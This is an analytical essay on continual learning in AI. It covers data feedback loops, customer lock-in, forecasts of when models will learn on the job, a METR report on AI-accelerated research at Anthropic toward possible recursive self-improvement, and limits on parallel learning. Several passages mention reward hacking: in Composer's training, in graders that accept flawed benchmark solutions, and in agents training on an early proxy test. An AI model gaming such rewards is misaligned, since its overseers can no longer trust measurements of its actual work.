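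A rival that copies a leader's way of learning doesn't get the lessons the leader has already learned with it. If the rival takes four months to copy the method and then gathers experience as fast as the leader, the leader will have five times as much experience one month after the rival starts gathering it, but only 1.17 times as much after two years. A head start therefore fades unless the leader uses it to win more customers. Search users responded weakly to quality, but a company that pays an AI agent for finished work may measure the results and switch providers more readily.

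### Why neither side has proved its case

The evidence for a lasting lead includes the rapid growth in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, and products such as Cursor's Composer that improve by training on their users' reactions. Both are compatible with a feedback loop, but two companies can grow quickly in an expanding market without either gaining a lasting lead over the other. Cursor's published tests compare one version of its model with another, so they don't show how much worse the model would be with fewer users.

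Revenue can also produce a similar loop. A company with more customers has more revenue to spend on computing power and researchers, which improve its models. Its lead could grow this way even if it never trained on users' conversations. The companies with the most use also tend to have the most computing power and staff, so it isn't easy to tell by comparing them how much of a lead comes from training on conversations and how much from greater resources.

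The evidence against a lasting lead has weaknesses too. Few laboratories are known to have trained their models continuously on use, so the changes at the top of Epoch AI's index may show little about what would happen if they did. The index measures general ability, whereas records of use might mainly improve skills that standard tests miss, such as guessing what a vague request means. Distillation may partly explain why followers are only four months behind, in which case the leaders' data could be valuable without giving them a lasting advantage. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant.

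An experiment like the one with Cliqz would be much more informative. A provider could train copies of one model on 1%, 10% and 100% of its usage records, using the same computing power for each, and compare them on common and rare tasks. If quality levelled off at 10%, a rival with a tenth of the users would be at little disadvantage. If quality kept rising on rare tasks, the provider would also need to test whether customers cared enough to switch.

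### When the model and the product belong to different companies

Many people use a model through another company's product, so neither company automatically has the full record of each interaction. When a developer uses an OpenAI model in Cursor's editor, OpenAI's servers produce the reply, but Cursor's software can record how the developer reacts to it. Since OpenAI doesn't train on paid API data by default, Cursor is better placed to learn from these interactions.

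OpenAI, however, controls access to the model. In August 2026, after Cursor was bought by SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, OpenAI announced that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor would still have its existing records and could still train Composer, which it built from an open model. But developers who prefer OpenAI's models might move to another editor, and Cursor would then stop learning from their reactions. OpenAI would give up Cursor's business, but it has its own coding agent, Codex, so it can provide both the model and the product.

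An experiment in China gives a rough idea of what a company can lose when a market leader cuts off its access. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller search engine that used data from the country's leading one. Removing that data lowered the click-through rate on search suggestions by 4.6%, as Klein and colleagues report. The smaller engine still had its own data, and its algorithm could adjust to the loss. Losing a leading AI model could do more damage to a product that has no good replacement.

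The purchase of Cursor also shows that a company can buy a source of interaction data. In most economic models of data feedback loops, a follower has to win users before it can learn from them. A wealthy follower can instead buy a product that already has users and train its own model on their reactions, as far as the product's privacy terms allow. This makes a leader's data less of a barrier to large companies, but does little to help small ones.

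### Keeping customers without having the best model

A provider can also keep a customer because its assistant has learned how that customer works. Patel describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. The right answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides. An assistant that had learned this would give the laboratory a reason to stay with its provider, but the learning would not improve the general model.

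Suppose a firm's current assistant completes 90% of its jobs correctly. A rival is better in general but hasn't learned from the firm's work, so it would start at 84% and rise steadily to 94% over six months. At 100 jobs a month, switching would mean six fewer jobs completed correctly over those six months than keeping the current assistant. After that the firm would gain four a month, so it would have made up the loss seven and a half months after switching. If the best model changes every seven weeks, several newer models will have taken the lead by then. Customers could therefore keep the same assistant for years while the top of the index keeps changing.

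A firm loses much less by switching if it can take its old assistant's notes with it. If the notes let the new assistant start at 89%, switching makes up for that loss in about ten weeks. Tablan and colleagues found that one model's notes can help another. A private adapter, however, works only with its own model. A firm that wants to be able to switch should therefore keep as much as it can in plain text.

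However, customers may stay with a product even if they haven't built up anything worth keeping. In another part of their experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted and switched were still using it. When asked why they had kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. An AI provider might keep many of its customers in the same way, even if its assistant remembered nothing about them.

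## Forecasts of how learning on the job would change AI progress

Forecasters have mostly asked how much faster AI would improve if models learned from their work as people do. AI might improve suddenly once someone finds a method that works, or steadily as models write better notes and handle longer contexts. Learning on the job might also change little, because training before release already gives models most of the skills they need.

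### What each path would look like in data

Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish these paths because they test a fresh copy of a model, one that hasn't yet done any work. Continual Learning Bench compares a fresh copy with an experienced one, which could distinguish the paths if the experience came from, say, a month in the job. Each cell in the table gives two invented success rates, the first for a fresh copy and the second for an experienced one.

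| Path | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 50% / 55% | 55% / 60% | 60% / 85% |
| Steady gains | 50% / 55% | 55% / 64% | 60% / 73% |
| Little change | 50% / 55% | 66% / 70% | 82% / 85% |

After two years, the experienced copy succeeds 85% of the time on both the "jump" and "little change" paths. Experience accounts for 25 points of that on the "jump" path but only 3 on the "little change" path. Shared updates make the effect of experience harder to measure, because the next fresh copy starts with what earlier copies learned. To measure how much those lessons helped, a provider would have to train a comparison model without any records of use.

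The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a precedent for a jump in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of progress since 2023. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A working method of continual learning could produce the same pattern, but so could any other important invention.

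### Waiting for a method

Dwarkesh Patel has argued since June 2025 that notes can't replace real learning. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone once, fails, and writes advice for the next student, who has also never played. He thinks no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, however many students had contributed to it.

In his 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does, as thezvi recounts in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He gave the same odds that by 2028 an agent could do all of his small business's taxes, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Some months later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

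Part of Patel's case for a long wait is that even simple ideas take years to get working. Two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. thezvi replies that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that building it took about four months once people knew it worked. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this limitation could last until someone discovers a "magic trick". According to Transformer, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the solution is three to five big papers away. These views don't establish a date, because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen by extrapolating a trend.

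Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. He expects AI to surpass people at programming first, which would speed up research so much that an invention that seems to belong in 2032 would arrive later that same year.

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that continual learning may be an easier problem than it seems, but he didn't say when or how it would be solved. He has also talked on Patel's podcast about achieving it through context and notes, so his optimism may not depend on a breakthrough.

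### Better notes, release by release

The LessWrong essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* predicted in early 2026 that notes and long contexts would become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The essay explains that models were bad at writing useful notes because a model has to predict what information a fresh copy will lack, which requires separating what it has just learned from what was already in its weights.

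The essay proposes training models to do this:

1. The model finishes a task and writes notes.
2. Fresh copies attempt other tasks with those notes in their context. Most of the tasks are similar to the first, and about a tenth are unrelated.
3. Training rewards the model for the copies' combined results, minus a penalty for the length of the notes.

The unrelated tasks teach a model to ignore notes that don't apply. The author hadn't tried the method, but it needs no new kind of training.

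On this path, an AI system keeps the facts of a particular job in notes, while its general ability improves only when the next model arrives. A commenter on the essay adds that documentation published online can end up in the next model's training text, and so in its weights. This process is slow, and it does not work for a firm that keeps its documents private.

The experiments on streams of tasks support the forecast for facts and procedures, but not for skills such as resisting manipulation. Even for skills, thezvi thinks Patel underestimates how useful notes are, because a model can also pass on programs and tools. With enough work, thezvi says, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. The model itself would still be unable to play, but that might not matter to an employer who only wants the music.

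### Skills that come before release

Nathan Lambert's view that larger systems will gain something like human learning as a by-product of scale implies that learning on the job would add little. Replying to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued more narrowly that a lack of such learning wasn't what held models back on most useful tasks. He said software agents in 2025 couldn't match what a person does in three hours, mainly because they got confused or planned badly, and that a month working in the same codebase wouldn't have fixed this.

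Models have since become much better at long tasks through new releases. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude was a plain chatbot in late 2023, and that by late 2025 Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours. This fits Greenblatt's argument, but as models stop failing for other reasons, a growing share of their remaining failures could come from not knowing the particular workplace.

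In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He blames models' weak judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough. Another reason may be that the model doesn't improve during that month, as a new colleague would.

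Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, thinks the most likely way for AI progress to be slow is that models master whatever people put into benchmarks, but real work still differs from the benchmarks and continual learning proves extremely hard. He considers this scenario unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new situations.

### Patel's eight predictions

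In August 2026, Patel turned from when continual learning will arrive to what would follow. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects that:

- monthly or quarterly inspections will make more sense than a single safety check before release;
- safety researchers will need methods that still work while a model's weights keep changing;
- AI models will become more different from one another as they gather different experience;
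- being ahead will pay more, because the best model gets the most useful work and feedback;
- companies will release their best models sooner;
- customers will find it costly to leave a provider, which can then charge more;
- providers will offer discounts for permission to train on customers' work, and may keep their best models from firms that refuse;
- large organisations will be able to run private versions of a model much more cheaply than individuals.

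The last prediction follows from the fact that a chip has to load a model's weights from memory for each step, and a single load can serve many replies at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 replies in progress. A large company could have that many in progress on a private model, but one person with a private model might use computing power over a hundred times less efficiently. This inefficiency arises only if storing what a model learns from each user requires a full set of new weights, because users with small adapters can share the same base model.

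Some of the predictions conflict. If a company merges what all its copies have learned, the copies should become more alike, but if it keeps the lessons separate, a large user base is worth less. Patel acknowledges that merging may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but expects companies to manage it in time. He also sounds more confident that leads will last than he did in December 2025, perhaps because he now has a complete solution in mind rather than the early versions he expected rivals to copy.

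### Did 2026 bring a satisfying solution?

The easiest forecast to check came from Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He didn't define "satisfying", so whether he was right depends on the criteria. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting old memories. A satisfying solution should also work in a product that people use. The table applies these four criteria to what was publicly known in early December 2026.

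| Criterion | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Collects its own training data | Cursor gathers reactions to Composer automatically, but its staff design the rewards and have had to repair them | Partly |
| Works out what the problem is | Models have inferred the rules of very simple games | Barely |
| Keeps old skills | Self-distillation does well with small models and a few skills, but long sequences still cause losses | Partly |
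| Works in ordinary products | Notes do, but leading assistants aren't known to put each customer's lessons into their weights | Partly |

By these criteria, the prediction had not come true with less than a month to go. A looser definition that counted notes would make it true, but assistants already had memory features when Douglas spoke, so he presumably meant something more. People in the field also still treated the problem as open. In August, Patel wrote about a future time when continual learning "actually works", and in September Millidge described a future in which nobody solves it.

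Anthropic could have an undisclosed method, so this judgment is based only on public evidence. Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. Physical Intelligence's robots made progress, but nobody can check that forecast without a record of what people expected.

### Two loops that people confuse

Patel's predictions concern the data feedback loop, which depends on customers. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a different loop, in which a model helps its developer's researchers write code and run experiments, so they build a better model sooner, and that model helps them even more. This loop doesn't require customers or models that learn after release. Its extreme form is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

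The loops overlap when a developer's own staff use its model, because the company could also train on records of their work. But they give companies opposite incentives about releasing a model. If a model improves mainly through customers' work, it misses out on experience every month it stays private. Patel notes that Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and he thinks no company could accept such a delay once continual learning works. But a company can keep a model private and still move ahead if the model is most valuable for building its successor.

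How long companies hold back their best models is therefore a rough public sign of which loop matters more to them, though safety tests and limited computing power also delay releases. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in November. That is easier to explain if such models are used mainly for research.

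### Anthropic's faster progress

Those models come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, and it published its findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report at length.

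METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer unreleased models. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models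 could still see one step up with Mythos and no other change in the trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

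METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers who use AI as an assistant. A researcher who asks Claude to write the code for an experiment gets her result sooner even if Claude learns nothing from the session. So even if the estimate is exactly right, it isn't evidence that models are learning from customers' work. No customer had used the unreleased models that raised the estimate, although those models could have been trained on records from users of older ones. Rodriguez writes that new data might have helped start the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The published findings don't measure how much any users' records contributed.

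The finding does affect estimates of when someone might solve continual learning. If Patel assumed the old pace of research when he gave even odds for the end of 2032, and research then ran 1.9 times as fast from October 2025, the same work would be finished during 2029, much closer to Kokotajlo's date. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and finding a new way for AI to learn may not be well specified.

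Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the figure needn't contradict a doubling for the whole company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. A year's work would then take

$$0.45 + \frac{0.55}{12} \approx 0.50$$

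years, so progress would double. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast as before. The slow part, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, would set the pace.

### The case for slow contact with the world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that the slow part of improving at most skills lies outside the company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without becoming equally good at the work those tests represent.

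He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it. He gives the board game Dominion as an example. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write persuasively about the game, but it isn't very good at playing it. In his view, better sample efficiency wouldn't help where the right data doesn't exist.

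Simulation is difficult because someone has to know what counts as success. Reed notes that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark. He thinks the problem is worse in markets, where no simulation can show whether people will want a new product because that depends on choices they haven't made yet. A developer could build its own factories and shops to get this information, but that would be slow and expensive.

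One objection is that AI researchers could develop an excellent continual learning method inside the data centre and then deploy an agent that learns any job within days. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. The experiments on agents partly support him, because ACE did well in one test and poorly in another. But researchers can still use such tests to rule out methods that fail everywhere, and a data centre can run a great many tests.

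METR's finding is consistent with Reed's view, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where he also expects quick progress. He doesn't disagree with Patel about the value of deployment either. If Reed is right, the research loop can't produce broad competence without the customer loop, and how fast AI improves will depend on how fast it gains experience of real work.

### Ten thousand copies and a six-month wait

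Many copies can gather that experience at once and pool it, as Patel argued in 2025. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten and took part in the September discussion, described a similar argument about AI research. People imagine that once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, hundreds of thousands of copies running on ever faster chips will overcome every other bottleneck. O'Neill thinks the outcome depends on how far today's training methods fall short of the best learner a chip could run.

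In one hour, 10,000 copies of an AI system gather 10,000 hours of experience, about five years of full-time work for one person. They can learn from all of it the same day if results arrive immediately, as they do when a program passes or fails its tests. But running more copies doesn't shorten the wait for slower results, such as the effect of changing how a company trains new employees, which might take six months to appear.

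Parallel work can nevertheless save a lot of time. For example, a training course might depend on six choices, each with ten options, only one of which is right. Each trial takes six months and shows how many choices were right before the first mistake. One person running one trial at a time may need ten trials for each choice, or 60 in all. An organisation with 100 copies of an AI system can test every combination of options for two choices at once, and with 10,000 copies it can do the same for four.

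| Trials at once | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 60 | up to 30 years |
| 100 | 3 | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 2 | 12 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6 months |

The first hundred copies save up to 28 and a half years. Going from 10,000 copies to a million saves six months, and no number of copies can bring the total below six months. Learning in parallel is therefore a strong reply to the claim that AI must learn a job at a human pace, but it doesn't remove the wait that Reed describes.

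The example also assumes that enough trials are available. A million copies need a million groups of new employees. Some kinds of work, such as running a national election campaign, allow far fewer trials. Trials can also interfere with each other. If 10,000 agents pitch similar companies to the same investors, the investors will soon respond differently, and what the agents learned in the first week may no longer apply.

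Copies could avoid much of the waiting by learning from an early sign of the result. If a test after two weeks predicted how the new employees would be doing after six months, 10,000 copies could finish their two rounds in a month. But the agents would be training on the test, with the same risk of reward hacking as in Composer's training. To check whether the test still predicts good work, someone would have to wait the full six months, and repeat this whenever the agents changed how they taught.
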